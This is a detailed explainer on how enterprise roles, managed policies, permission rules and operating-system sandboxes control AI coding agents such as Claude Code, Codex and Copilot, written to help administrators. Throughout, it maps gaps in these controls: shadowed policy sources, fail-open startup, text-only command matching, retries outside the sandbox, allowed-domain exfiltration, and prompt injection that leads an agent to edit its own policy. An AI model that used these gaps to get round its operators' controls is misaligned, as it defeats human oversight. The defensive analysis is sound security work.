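GitHub uses both permissive and restrictive rules for Copilot, depending on where the conflict arises. A person can receive Copilot from several organisations within one GitHub enterprise. The enterprise can set a policy for everybody or let each organisation choose. If the organisations choose differently, the least restrictive choice usually applies, according to GitHub's October 2026 documentation.

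GitHub published a list of 18 policies in August, and 14 of them use the least restrictive organisation's setting, including those for the cloud agent, the command-line agent, the editor's agent mode and MCP servers. The four exceptions use the most restrictive organisation's setting, a rule GitHub reserves for its most sensitive features. These four policies cover access to usage metrics, indexing of repositories outside GitHub, suggestions that match public code, and code review for people without a licence.

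This idea of sensitivity is narrow because the four exceptions cover only data, copyright and licensing. Features that let an agent edit code or run commands follow the permissive rule. So an organisation that disables the command-line agent for its contractors cannot block it for a contractor who also has a licence from another organisation in the same enterprise that allows it.

If a person has licences from two separate enterprises, the most restrictive policy applies, except for GitHub Spark and paid use of AI credits. This rule is likely to affect contractors, who may hold licences from two clients. If one client disables the command-line agent, the contractor also loses it while working for the other.

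GitHub has been moving toward additive rules for access to models. GitHub's *Enterprise teams model policy targeting in public preview* (2026) describes an optional mode in which administrators choose a baseline of models for the enterprise and grant extra ones to teams. A person can use a model everywhere if any of their teams has been granted it. Organisations' model settings no longer apply, and neither do other enterprises' model restrictions when the person uses this enterprise's licence. Administrators can still disable a model for the whole enterprise. GitHub plans to move more controls to the team level.

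In ChatGPT, an administrator can designate a custom role as a Lockdown Mode role, which removes permissions. ChatGPT first takes the union of a user's ordinary roles and then removes whatever Lockdown Mode forbids. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the mode as an extra layer on top of existing settings. It is meant to stop a prompt injection from sending confidential data out of the company.

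Lockdown Mode limits web browsing to cached pages. It also disables deep research (long automated web investigations), agent mode and file downloads for analysis. Apps remain under the workspace's own controls. Granting more permissions through another role does not lift the restrictions, so an owner has to remove the person or group from the Lockdown Mode role.

According to OpenAI's December 2026 documentation, Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. If a company puts its contractors in a Lockdown Mode role, their coding agent keeps the same network access, so the agent needs separate limits in its own policy.

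The table shows how each rule applies to Dana, who belongs to one restrictive group and one permissive group. For Copilot, two organisations or enterprises take the place of the groups, because GitHub's rule depends on who supplied the licence.

| Product and rule | Restrictive side | Permissive side | Dana's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude features: union under a ceiling | Claude Code off | Claude Code on | Can use Claude Code if the organisation has it on |
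| Claude connectors: stricter of the organisation's policy and the best role grant | Jira blocked | Jira always allowed | Needs approval if that is the organisation's policy |
| ChatGPT ordinary roles: union | Web search Off | Web search On | Can search the web |
| ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode: restriction wins | Lockdown Mode role | Agent mode On | Cannot use agent mode; Codex network access unchanged |
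| Codex managed policy: first match | Read-only sandbox | Sandbox with writing allowed | Depends on which group comes first |
| Copilot, two organisations: usually least restrictive | Command-line agent off | Command-line agent on | Can use it |
| Copilot, two enterprises: almost always most restrictive | Command-line agent off | Command-line agent on | Cannot use it |
| Devin, direct and group roles in one organisation: additive | Questions about the code only | Ordinary member | Has a member's permissions |
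| Cursor groups: loosest sandbox setting | Sandbox on | Sandbox off | Runs without a sandbox |

A company that uses several of these products cannot expect one set of groups to produce the same permissions in each. The safest design is to place each person in only one group that carries agent permissions, so that there are no roles to combine.

### What role permissions can express

Role permissions in these products cover features, models, connectors and administration. Anthropic's November 2026 list has 31 features, six of which directly concern Claude Code. These six control whether a member can use Claude Code at all, run it in the cloud, steer it remotely, run it faster, run it on a schedule, or use it for very large tasks. None of the 31 features refers to a repository, a command or a file.

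A Claude role lists the models a member may use and can cap each model's effort on a task. When a member has several roles, the highest cap applies. Connector levels apply to individual tools. Administrative permissions cover areas such as billing, privacy and user management.

In Devin Desktop, roles cover only administration. As of June 2026, Devin's *Role Based Access & Management* lists permissions for tasks such as reading analytics, changing billing, setting up single sign-on and deleting users. The default role for ordinary users has none of these permissions, and a separate setting controls whether a person can use the product at all. Tightening these roles does not change how the agent behaves on a developer's computer.

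Ferraiolo and Kuhn's original model attached transactions to roles. A transaction was a particular procedure together with the data it could access. A bank teller's role might include recording a savings deposit, with access only to the fields a deposit changes. The Claude Code permission is far broader than such a transaction. It cannot confine Dana's agent to correcting the invoice date, or forbid a single terminal command.

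Roles also cannot limit where data goes after the agent has read it. Suppose the Engineering role can read the customer database through a connector, and the Contractors role can post to a Slack channel shared with an outside firm. People with only one of these roles cannot use these connectors to copy customer records into the channel, but Dana's agent can because Dana has both roles. Each administrator may have made a sensible decision about one role, but combining the roles created a route that neither administrator considered.

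### Roles that can edit roles

A custom role in Claude can include permission to manage Identity & Access, an administrative area. Anthropic warns that members with this permission can edit groups and roles, including their own, and so expand their access. It recommends giving the permission only to trusted security and IT administrators.

Suppose Sam, in IT support, manages single sign-on. Anthropic grants permission for each administrative area as a whole, so anyone allowed to edit the login settings can also edit roles. Sam's role does not include Claude Code, but Sam can add it to that role and then use it if the organisation has it turned on.

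The ceiling may not limit Sam either. Anthropic ordinarily lets only Owners change the organisation-wide feature switches. But an option called Owner access, in beta in November 2026, gives a custom role all of an Owner's administrative permissions, and anyone who can manage Identity & Access can turn it on. A company should assume that Sam can gain all the powers of an Owner, but not those reserved for the Primary Owner.

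ChatGPT gives this power to fewer people. Only workspace Owners can create, delete or assign custom roles, according to OpenAI. On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can let a group's manager edit some settings in the roles assigned to that group. If several groups share a role, the manager's edit changes permissions for all of them, including groups the manager has no authority over.

In Devin, people with permission to manage account membership can define roles and assign account-level ones, so they can probably expand their own access. One level below, an organisation's administrators can assign custom roles to their members but cannot create or edit those roles.

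## How central policy reaches the machine where the agent runs

A company can revoke a developer's access to Claude Code by changing their role, because Anthropic's servers supply the model and can refuse the developer's next request. The servers have much less control after they send a response. If the model proposes deleting a folder, the command runs on the developer's laptop without passing through Anthropic, so a role cannot make the harness prompt for approval first.

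Managed policy fills this gap by putting the company's settings on the laptop, where the harness reads them. The policy has to reach every machine, stay current, and override Dana's own settings. The harness also needs a rule for what to do when the policy fails to arrive.

### Delivery channels

Claude Code, Codex and Copilot all accept policy from the vendor's server, from a file in a system folder, and from the device management software (often called MDM) that IT departments use to configure company laptops remotely.

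Different people set policy through these channels. According to Anthropic, only Owners and the Primary Owner can edit Claude Code's server policy, while the IT department usually controls the device profile and the system file. Codex administrators write the server policy on a web page. GitHub stores Copilot's server policy as a file in one of the enterprise's private repositories, so changes to it can go through the same review as code changes. GitHub's *Enterprise team specialization for managed settings* (2026) recommends making that repository visible to staff so they can propose changes.

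Claude Code fetches the server policy when it starts and then every hour. Most changes take effect in a running session, but a few, such as a new default model, take effect only at the next launch. Copilot programs on a developer's machine also pick up changes within about an hour, or immediately after a restart. The Copilot cloud agent picks them up when it receives its next task, as GitHub (2026) announced in July.

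Codex keeps a signed copy of the policy on the machine. This copy was originally valid for one hour, according to *cloud-requirements* (2026), an OpenAI engineer's note in a public copy of the Codex source code. *Commit graph* (2026), the change log for that public copy of the source code, records that OpenAI cut the period to 30 minutes in February and added a refresh every five minutes. According to OpenAI's June documentation, a saved policy applies immediately. If those intervals still hold, however, a program already running may take a few minutes to receive it.

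Some Claude Code policy changes also need the developer's consent. A policy can include hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points, so anyone who controls the policy can run commands on every laptop it reaches. In an interactive session, Claude Code therefore shows the developer any hook or similarly risky setting before applying it, and exits if the developer refuses. In an automated run, it cannot show this dialog, so it applies the settings without asking, for that run only.

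### When several sources supply a policy

Claude Code ranks the server policy first, the device profile second and the system file third. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one setting and ignores nearly everything in the others.

Once the server policy contains any setting, Claude Code uses that policy and ignores the device profile. For example, an IT department may have deployed a device profile that stops the agent from reading a folder of customer records. If an Owner later adds a welcome message for developers in the web console, and it is the first setting entered there, the agent can read the folder again unless another rule stops it. Claude Code shows no warning, although its status command lists the sources it skipped. Anthropic exempts some settings from this rule, including certain sandbox locks and blocks on connectors, but not ordinary rules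 about reading files.

An administrator can configure Claude Code to merge the sources instead. Claude Code then uses the strictest value for locks and combines lists. But combining lists adds the lower-ranked source's permissions to the policy, so Anthropic advises merging only if administrators control every source.

Codex merges its sources one field at a time, in the same order of priority. If the server policy limits the sandbox and the system file limits approvals, both limits apply. The welcome message would not have removed a restriction in Codex, because the lower-ranked source still fills every field the server policy leaves unset. If both sources set the same field, the server's value applies, even if it is looser.

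Copilot ranks the device profile above the server policy, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*. But this order matters little for many security settings. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, as of November 2026, states that a deny rule in any source blocks the action for everyone, and that an action runs without a prompt only if every source with an allow list includes it.

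The same two lists can therefore have opposite effects. If the server policy allows only the test command and the system file allows only the deployment command, Claude Code in merge mode runs both without prompting the user. Copilot prompts the user before running either, because neither command is on both lists.

### Requirements and defaults

A managed policy can contain requirements, which users cannot relax, and defaults, which are only starting values. Codex keeps them in separate files. The first line below is a requirement and the second is a default:

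```
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"
```

With these settings, Dana's agent starts with permission to write in the project folder. Dana can switch it to read-only for the session but cannot give it full access to the machine. If Dana's own settings specify full access, Codex falls back to a permitted mode and notifies Dana. The agent returns to the default at the next start.

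Claude Code puts enforced settings and defaults in one file, so an administrator has to know which is which. A managed model setting is only a default, and Dana can choose another model at launch unless the administrator also restricts the list of available models. Dana can't remove the company's entries from an allow list but can, by default, add more, and each one lets the agent take another action without asking.

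A separate lock makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and repositories. These include protective rules, such as one a team put in its repository to keep the agent away from production settings. Anthropic advises moving such rules into the managed policy before turning the lock on.

In Copilot, an administrator needs three settings to make the sandbox mandatory. The first turns it on and stops users from switching it off in their own configuration. The second stops them from leaving it for the rest of a session when a prompt offers that choice. The third blocks the agent if the sandbox can't start.

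### When the policy does not arrive

If Claude Code cannot fetch the server policy, it uses the copy from its last successful fetch and warns the developer. On a machine with no copy, it starts without the server policy, although any device profile or system file still applies.

Even when a first launch succeeds, the agent may work briefly before the restrictions load. If Dana signs in as the program starts, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy. If the policy hasn't arrived by then, it opens the session while the fetch continues. In any other first launch, it opens the session without waiting.

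For a developer who connects directly to Anthropic, the risk comes from partial network failures, in which the model responds but the policy does not load. A complete loss of network is less serious because the agent cannot reach the model either.

A company can close this gap by setting Claude Code to fail closed, so that it refuses to start unless it has fetched a fresh policy. If the company delivers this setting only from the server, a machine that has never received the server policy won't have it, so the setting also belongs in the device profile or system file. The setting applies only when a session starts, so if a later hourly refresh fails, an open session continues under the old policy. Developers also cannot start Claude Code when the policy service is unreachable.

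Anthropic can also require the policy for logins on Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code can then start with a recent stored copy, but it will not open a session without a policy.

Sources conflict on whether Codex runs without the server policy when it cannot fetch it. OpenAI's June 2026 documentation describes delivery as best-effort. Codex uses a valid stored copy if it has one and otherwise tries several times to fetch the policy. If every attempt fails, it continues without the policy. But *Commit graph* records a change on 27 February 2026 that made the command-line program fail closed, with a plan to extend this to the component behind other Codex programs. The June page may be out of date. A company that depends on the server policy should test each Codex program on a new machine that cannot reach the policy service. It can also repeat the most important limits in the system file,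 which needs no network connection.

Copilot normally uses a stored copy of the policy for up to an hour and can fall back to an older copy if a download fails. An administrator can require a fresh download at startup. If that download fails, the command-line agent and the Copilot app restrict the operations the policy would govern, and Visual Studio Code blocks Copilot features until a download succeeds.

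A policy can also contain errors. Claude Code drops an invalid entry and keeps the rest, but it treats many security switches as on if it cannot read their value. If it cannot read a list of denied actions, it also suspends the allow list beside it, so that the permissions never apply without their restrictions. It does not start if a system file has broken syntax. But if an administrator has restricted the file so that the developer's account cannot read it, and no other administrator's source supplies a policy, Claude Code starts without one.

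### Policies for groups

Dana's role depends on Dana's groups, but for most of 2026 Claude Code's server policy did not vary by group. At the end of August, Anthropic stated that the web console could not yet apply a policy to a specific group. One Anthropic page still listed this limit on 24 November, but by 29 November another stated that companies on the Enterprise plan can give each group its own server policy. The newer statement is probably correct, and an Owner can check it in the console.

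Under a single policy, a company could give Contractors and Engineering different features but not different rules for the same feature. Once Dana had Claude Code through the Engineering role, Dana's agent ran under the same server policy as a permanent engineer's. The company had to either apply its contractor restrictions to everybody or leave contractors as unrestricted as its engineers.

A company can also send a different profile or file to contractors' laptops, which works on any plan. This ties the policy to the machine, so a contractor who borrows an employee's laptop gets the employee's policy. Another option is Anthropic's self-hosted gateway, a server that the company runs between Claude Code and the model provider. The gateway delivers policy based on a user's groups in the identity provider, but the company has to maintain the server.

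Codex supported group policies earlier, and OpenAI has since changed how they combine. In June, Codex applied only the first matching policy. According to the November version of OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, Codex works through the list from top to bottom and can apply several policies to one person. An administrator can mark a policy "Stops after match", which makes Codex skip everything below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace.

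The option to stop after a match can remove a limit by accident. If the baseline policy forbids the agent from using desktop applications and the Engineering policy above it stops after a match, the restriction won't apply to engineers unless the Engineering policy repeats it. OpenAI lets administrators preview the result for a chosen user before saving.

Codex can also vary its sandbox limits by machine, for example allowing the agent to write files on a build server but not on laptops. It identifies machines by name, and OpenAI warns against treating a name as proof of a device's identity.

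In July 2026, Copilot's managed settings applied to the whole enterprise. Since August, an enterprise can let teams override individual settings. A team's value replaces the enterprise's default, and for the sandbox it replaces the whole block of settings. If the enterprise turns the sandbox on and forbids users to leave it, a team file that only turns the sandbox on removes the ban on leaving. A team cannot restore the mode that skips all approvals once the enterprise has disabled it.

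### Which surfaces a policy covers

Vendors offer the same agent in a terminal, an editor, a desktop app and the cloud, and a policy may reach only some of these. The table shows where Claude Code's policy can come from in each case, based on Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026. Cowork, part of the Claude desktop app, runs on Claude Code and works in folders the user chooses.

| Where the agent runs | Server policy | Device profile or system file |
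|---|---|---|
| Terminal, editor extensions, Code tab of the desktop app | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud session on Anthropic's machines | Yes | No |
| Cloud session on the company's own machines | Yes | A file in the machine's image, by default only if the server policy is empty |
| Cowork on the user's computer | No | Yes |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine or in the cloud | No | No |
| Terminal session through another model provider | Only through a self-hosted gateway | Yes |

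A company that writes its policy only in the web console therefore restricts Dana in the desktop app's Code tab but not in Cowork, which is in the same window. If the company uses only device profiles, the policy covers Dana's laptop but not Dana's cloud sessions. Most companies with both local and cloud users need both channels, so one source can again hide the other unless the company puts the same limits in each.

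Another gap arises when developers use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, because Claude Code then does not fetch the server policy from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the limits on models that an Enterprise company sets in its admin settings do not reach these sessions either, so the company has to set them in the device profile or system file. Automated jobs can also fall outside the policy, because a key from Anthropic's developer platform belongs to a separate organisation there, and a job that uses the key receives that organisation's policy, if there is one.

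By default, a laptop's Windows policy does not apply to Claude Code sessions in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a feature many developers use to run Linux programs on Windows. In these sessions, Claude Code reads only the Linux policy file. An administrator can extend the Windows policy to them with one setting.

OpenAI says Codex's managed configuration covers its local programs (the desktop app, command-line program and editor extension). *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses all three policy channels for its own staff and tests different settings by team. Codex fetches the server policy when a user signs in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account, so a company that allows other logins also needs device profiles or system files. Cloud tasks run on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI provides separate role permissions for local and cloud work. A company that has written rules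 only for laptops can withhold the cloud permission until it has reviewed the cloud settings.

Copilot has the most complicated coverage because GitHub divides control between feature policies and managed settings. Feature policies determine which features people can use, but GitHub's *Supported surfaces for policies* says that not every policy applies everywhere. For example, turning off web search in Copilot does not cut off the cloud agent's internet access. GitHub also has separate policies for the Copilot app and the command-line agent, so disabling one leaves the other available.

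GitHub lets companies run other vendors' agents, such as Claude and Codex, on its site. Disabling the Copilot cloud agent does not disable these agents. A company's private registry of approved MCP servers covers the command-line agent and editors but, according to GitHub, not cloud agents.

Managed settings first covered the command-line agent and Visual Studio Code, and GitHub extended them to the Copilot app and the cloud agent in July. Which settings apply in the cloud still depends on how someone starts the task. Copilot can run there in a sandbox or on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and the two support different settings. In November, assigning an issue to Copilot always used GitHub Actions, even where a company's other cloud sessions ran in sandboxes. A company's lists of allowed and denied MCP servers also do not apply to servers that a repository defines in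 a custom agent profile. GitHub suggests using the cloud agent's firewall to block the domains those servers need.

### Who administers the device

All these local controls depend on a program that runs on the developer's own computer. Anthropic describes server-managed settings as a client-side control, not a security boundary, because users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. Similarly, OpenAI's engineers intended the signature on Codex's stored policy to prevent only unsophisticated tampering, according to *cloud-requirements*. A determined user could build a version of the program without the checks.

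Company-managed laptops offer better protection. Device profiles and system files can sit in locations that only an administrator can change, so Dana cannot edit the policy from an ordinary account. If Dana has administrator rights, the protection is much weaker, though device management software can restore the policy on a schedule. The agent runs with Dana's permissions, so a prompt injection that leads it to change its own policy file is more likely to succeed if Dana is an administrator.

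A policy applies only to the program that reads it, even if nobody can edit the policy. Claude Code's managed settings do not affect another tool that an employee uses to call the same model. To stop staff from using Claude through personal accounts, a company can use Anthropic's network-level control, which restricts the Claude organisations they can reach.

When a contractor works on a personal laptop, the company should rely mainly on checks that run on servers. Anthropic's servers enforce roles and connector levels, and GitHub enforces branch protections, whatever software sent the request. These checks can stop a forbidden push or connector call, but they cannot stop an agent on the laptop from deleting local files or running a program. A cloud session instead runs the agent on a machine that the contractor does not own.

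## Rules on single actions and the operating-system sandbox

Once a managed policy reaches Dana's laptop, the harness applies it to every action the model proposes. Permission rules determine whether an action may start, and sandbox settings limit the files and network a running command can reach. The harness checks the rules against the text of the request, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the program, so each may cover gaps the other leaves.

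### How Claude Code evaluates its rules

A Claude Code rule names a tool and usually adds a pattern in parentheses. Bash is the tool that runs terminal commands, so `Bash(git log *)` covers commands that begin with "git log", which lists past changes to the code. The asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026, Claude Code handles each proposed action like this:

```
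if any deny rule matches:         block the action
otherwise, if any ask rule matches:    ask the user
otherwise, if any allow rule matches:  run the action
otherwise:                        the permission mode decides
```

How specific a rule is makes no difference. Anthropic's example uses `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud:

```
deny    Bash(aws *)
allow   Bash(aws s3 ls)
```

The allow rule is meant to let the agent list the company's cloud storage, but the listing command also matches the deny rule. Claude Code checks the deny rule first, so it blocks the command. An administrator therefore can't use these two rules to forbid every cloud command except this one. A broad ask rule overrides a narrow allow rule in the same way, so Claude Code prompts the user.

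The administrator can delete the deny rule and keep the allow rule. In Manual mode, Claude Code then lists the storage without asking but requests Dana's approval for other cloud commands. To block those other commands outright, the company can write a hook script that rejects every cloud command except the listing.

Because Claude Code checks deny rules first, no other rule can allow what one of them blocks. If either Dana's personal settings or the repository's settings deny an action, Claude Code blocks it, even if the other settings allow it. A hook that approves an action cannot override a deny or ask rule. The repository's allow rules take effect only after Dana confirms that the folder is trusted, but its deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict what Claude Code does.

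Mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, are an exception. A mod can approve an action that a deny rule blocks, unless the machine has managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login, either of which prevents this by default. A company whose developers run Claude Code on API keys therefore needs managed settings on their machines so that mods can't override its deny rules.

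A deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context. A deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available, but Claude Code blocks matching requests. Written instructions, such as "never push code" in the project's instruction file, influence what the model proposes but not what Claude Code permits.

If no rule matches, the result depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, Claude Code usually prompts the user, and in auto mode it sends most such actions to a second model. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only and normally runs without a prompt. A company cannot edit this list, but it can write an ask or deny rule for any command on it.

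### Several commands on one line

A terminal accepts several commands joined on one line. For example, Dana's agent might propose running the tests and then sending the result to GitHub:

```
npm test && git push
```

Claude Code splits a command line at the symbols that join commands and checks each command separately. The line runs without a prompt only if every command in it could run without one. Suppose Dana has a rule that allows `npm test` and no rule about pushing, and the agent tries to run a line that runs the tests and then pushes. The push needs approval, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks Dana. If Claude Code compared only the start of the line with the rule, permission to run the tests would also let the agent push.

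A deny or ask rule applies if any command on the line matches it, including one nested inside a loop or another command. If the company denies `git push`, for example, Claude Code blocks any line that contains it. Claude Code requests approval when it can't parse a command, and it treats any command longer than 10,000 characters this way.

Claude Code also splits a compound command when a user tells it to stop asking for approval. If the user permanently approves `git status && npm test`, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` is already on the read-only list. The saved rule applies in later sessions anywhere in that repository. Claude Code can save up to five rules from one compound command, so a developer's allow list can grow quickly.

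### Command rules in Codex

Codex compares its rules with the first words of a command. A shortened example from OpenAI's *Rules* covers viewing a pull request through GitHub's command-line tool:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
)
```

The last field contains an example command that the rule should match. Codex tests these examples when it loads the file, so an administrator can catch a mistyped pattern before relying on it. OpenAI describes the rules as experimental.

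The decision can be "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". If several rules match, Codex applies the most restrictive one. The two cloud rules from Anthropic's example would therefore have the same result in Codex, where a forbidden rule for `aws` would override an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`.

But "allow" grants more in Codex, where the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, so the operating system no longer limits the files or network it can reach. In Claude Code, an allow rule removes the prompt but does not by itself take the command out of an active sandbox. The difference narrows if the command fails inside the sandbox and the model retries it outside, because the same rule allows the retry without a prompt.

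According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, administrators can impose only "prompt" and "forbidden" rules. Codex merges these with the developer's own rules and applies the strictest decision, so a developer cannot loosen the company's rules. Administrators also cannot use their rules to send a command outside the sandbox on the developer's behalf. One of OpenAI's sample policies forbids the `rm` command, which deletes files, and gives a message suggesting an alternative. It also requires approval before the agent commits or pushes code.

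Codex splits a line only if it is a simple chain of plain commands. When a script uses more advanced features, Codex treats the whole script as one command that starts a shell, the program that interprets terminal commands. OpenAI calls this conservative, because an allow rule for one command inside the script cannot approve the rest. But by the same logic, a rule that forbids a command inside the script does not match. Another of OpenAI's sample policies reduces this risk by requiring approval whenever the agent starts a shell.

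### What a command rule cannot check

A command rule checks the text of a requested command, not what the program does. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A user or an agent can start the same program in many ways, so a list of patterns is unlikely to include them all. Claude Code catches some of these variants by ignoring certain common prefixes, such as one that sets a time limit, before it compares a command with the rules.

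Rules that depend on a command's arguments are weaker still. A company might try to restrict downloads to GitHub by putting GitHub's address in an allow rule for a download command. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile because a command can specify the same destination in several ways. It suggests denying the download commands and letting the agent use Claude Code's own web tool, whose rules match the hostname. A program can still evade the deny rule, so Anthropic recommends also using the sandbox's list of permitted domains when the restriction has to hold.

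A command that matches a rule exactly can still do something the rule's author didn't expect. The command `npm test` runs whatever the project defines as its tests, and Dana's agent can edit those files. Dana's rule for the test command therefore permits any program that the agent, or anyone else who can change the repository, puts in the tests. Rules for tools designed to start other programs have the same problem. Anthropic recommends that such a rule include the command the tool will run, so that it approves only that use of the tool.

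Better patterns cannot solve this problem, because the harness has to allow or block the command before the program runs. A hook can inspect the full command using the company's own logic, which helps with complicated cases, but it would also have to predict what the program will do.

### File rules

Suppose the invoicing repository contains a folder of customer records, and an administrator denies access to it with `Read(./customers/**)`. Claude Code then blocks its built-in file tools from reading those files. It also applies the rule to file commands it recognises, such as `cat`, and to files that a command names as its input or output. Anthropic describes the rule's coverage of the built-in search tools as best-effort.

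The rule doesn't cover commands that read files without naming them, or programs that open files themselves. If the invoice tests load a customer record as sample data and a test fails, the error message may contain the customer's name and address. The harness returns that message to the model as ordinary command output, so the model receives data from a folder the agent was not supposed to read, even though nobody tried to get around the rule.

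A rule that denies reading a file path also blocks the main editing tools on that path, but not the tool that edits notebooks, which are documents that mix code and results. To prevent every built-in tool from changing a file, an administrator has to add a separate rule that denies editing.

A deny rule can also protect the wrong folder. In Claude Code's rules, a path that starts with one slash is relative to a folder associated with the settings file, while a path from the top of the disk starts with two. If Dana writes `Read(/secrets/**)` as a deny rule in personal settings, it protects a folder inside Claude Code's settings directory and leaves the project's secrets folder readable. Because the rule is valid, Dana may wrongly believe the project's folder is protected.

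Claude Code handles links more carefully. A link is an entry in one folder that opens a file stored elsewhere. A deny rule applies if it matches either the link or the file it opens, while an allow rule has to match both. So if a link in the project folder opens Dana's private keys, permission to read the project doesn't let the file tools read the keys.

### How the sandbox works

A sandbox controls what a program can access, however the command that started it is written. The harness asks the operating system to start the command with reduced permissions, and the operating system then checks the program's attempts to open files or connect to the network. The OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the limits also apply to any process the command starts. If the sandbox denied access to the customer folder, the invoice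 tests could not open the records, even though `npm test` matches an allow rule.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* makes the same distinction. Claude Code checks a command before it runs, mainly by looking at its text. The operating system restricts the process while it runs, so the limits still apply if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, two existing tools for restricting programs. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox is off until a user or administrator turns it on. Commands can then write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. By default, they can still read almost the entire computer, including files where other tools store passwords and keys, so a company has to list the files it wants to protect.

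Sandboxed commands have no direct network connection. Most common tools connect through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested hostname against a list of permitted domains, which is initially empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts Dana when a command needs a new domain, but an administrator can make it block the request instead. Tools that do not use the proxy, including most database drivers, cannot connect.

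The sandbox also blocks writes to most of the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and code, even those in the project folder. Otherwise, a command could loosen the permission rules for the agent's next action.

An administrator can block access to credentials or mask them, which replaces a password or token with a placeholder. The command sends the placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved hosts. Anthropic's cloud sessions protect GitHub tokens in a similar way. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic, and on macOS Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them.

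The sandbox and the permission rules resolve overlapping paths differently. If the sandbox denies reading from Dana's home folder but allows reading from the project inside it, the narrower entry applies and commands can read the project. The same pair written as permission rules would block the project too, because deny rules override allow rules however specific the path. Copying a policy from one format to the other can therefore change its effect.

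Because the operating system confines the commands, Claude Code can run most of them without asking. According to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026), permission prompts fell by 84% after the company added the sandbox. In this mode, an ask rule for a specific command such as `git push` still triggers a prompt, but a general rule to ask before every terminal command normally doesn't apply inside the sandbox.

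### Actions outside Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox covers only terminal commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file tools, web tools, hooks and local connector programs run outside it. The file and web tools follow permission rules, while hooks and connector programs run with the developer's full access. To restrict all of them, a company can run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic warns that even there, data the agent can read can leak through any network access.

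Some commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, the model may try to run it again outside. In Manual mode, Dana must approve this unless an allow rule already covers the command. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

An administrator can close both gaps in the managed policy:

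```
"sandbox": {
  "enabled": true,
  "failIfUnavailable": true,
  "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
}
```

With this configuration, Claude Code does not start without a working sandbox and ignores requests to retry a command outside it. Anthropic says that, since a version released in September or October, the configuration also stops a repository's settings from loosening the sandbox.

Dana can still list commands in personal settings that always run outside the sandbox, because Anthropic offers no way to lock that list. Dana could already run these commands in an ordinary terminal, but excluding them from the sandbox lets the agent run them there too. If Dana excludes a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it with Dana's full access. Exclusions should be narrow and should not cover files that the agent can change.

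The domain list also has limits, because the proxy by default checks the hostname but does not inspect encrypted traffic. If a company allows github.com so that the agent can download a library, a command could also upload private code to someone else's repository there. Anthropic also warns that a program could disguise its real destination. A company that needs stronger control can run its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

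### Sandbox modes and domain lists in Codex

Codex applies a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three modes:

- **Read-only:** Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or to run commands that do more than read.
- **Workspace-write:** Codex can read files, edit the project and run ordinary commands in it, with network access off unless someone enables it.
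- **Danger-full-access:** Codex has no sandbox and can reach whatever the user's account can reach.

Codex recommends workspace-write mode for folders under version control, where a developer can usually recover an earlier version of a file, and read-only mode for other folders. Some subfolders stay read-only even in workspace-write mode, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings.

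Network access has one switch and a separate list of domains. The switch determines whether commands can use the network at all, and the list narrows that access. A developer who turns on the switch without the list gives commands unrestricted access, while one who writes a list but leaves the switch off gives them none. A list might look like this:

```
"api.openai.com"      = "allow"
"*.example.com"       = "allow"
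"blocked.example.com" = "deny"
```

The second line covers every subdomain of example.com, but not example.com itself. Deny always overrides allow, so commands cannot reach the blocked subdomain. Codex also blocks domain names that resolve to private network addresses, unless someone permits them. The check is not a guarantee, because an attacker who controls DNS may still be able to change the address afterward. OpenAI recommends an additional network control for companies that face this threat.

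Codex has a separate setting for web search, which by default uses a cache of pages that OpenAI maintains. The cache reduces exposure to instructions planted on live pages, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a newer format called permission profiles, which combines file and network limits under one name. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a more specific file path overrides a broader one, and deny takes precedence if two entries have the same path. A company can therefore deny access to a documents folder but restore access to one project inside it, which Claude Code's permission rules would not allow.

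A company switching to profiles has to remove its old sandbox settings. If any configuration file Codex loads contains an old sandbox mode, Codex uses the old settings and ignores the profile, unless a managed policy lists the permitted profiles.

### Limits on native Windows

Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. Commands run without one unless the company requires a sandbox, in which case Claude Code does not start. Developers can instead run Claude Code in the current version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, where the Linux sandbox works.

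Codex has a native Windows sandbox, but OpenAI needed two designs to control network access properly. In September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. The existing Windows tools did not suit an agent that needs to run many different programs on the developer's own files.

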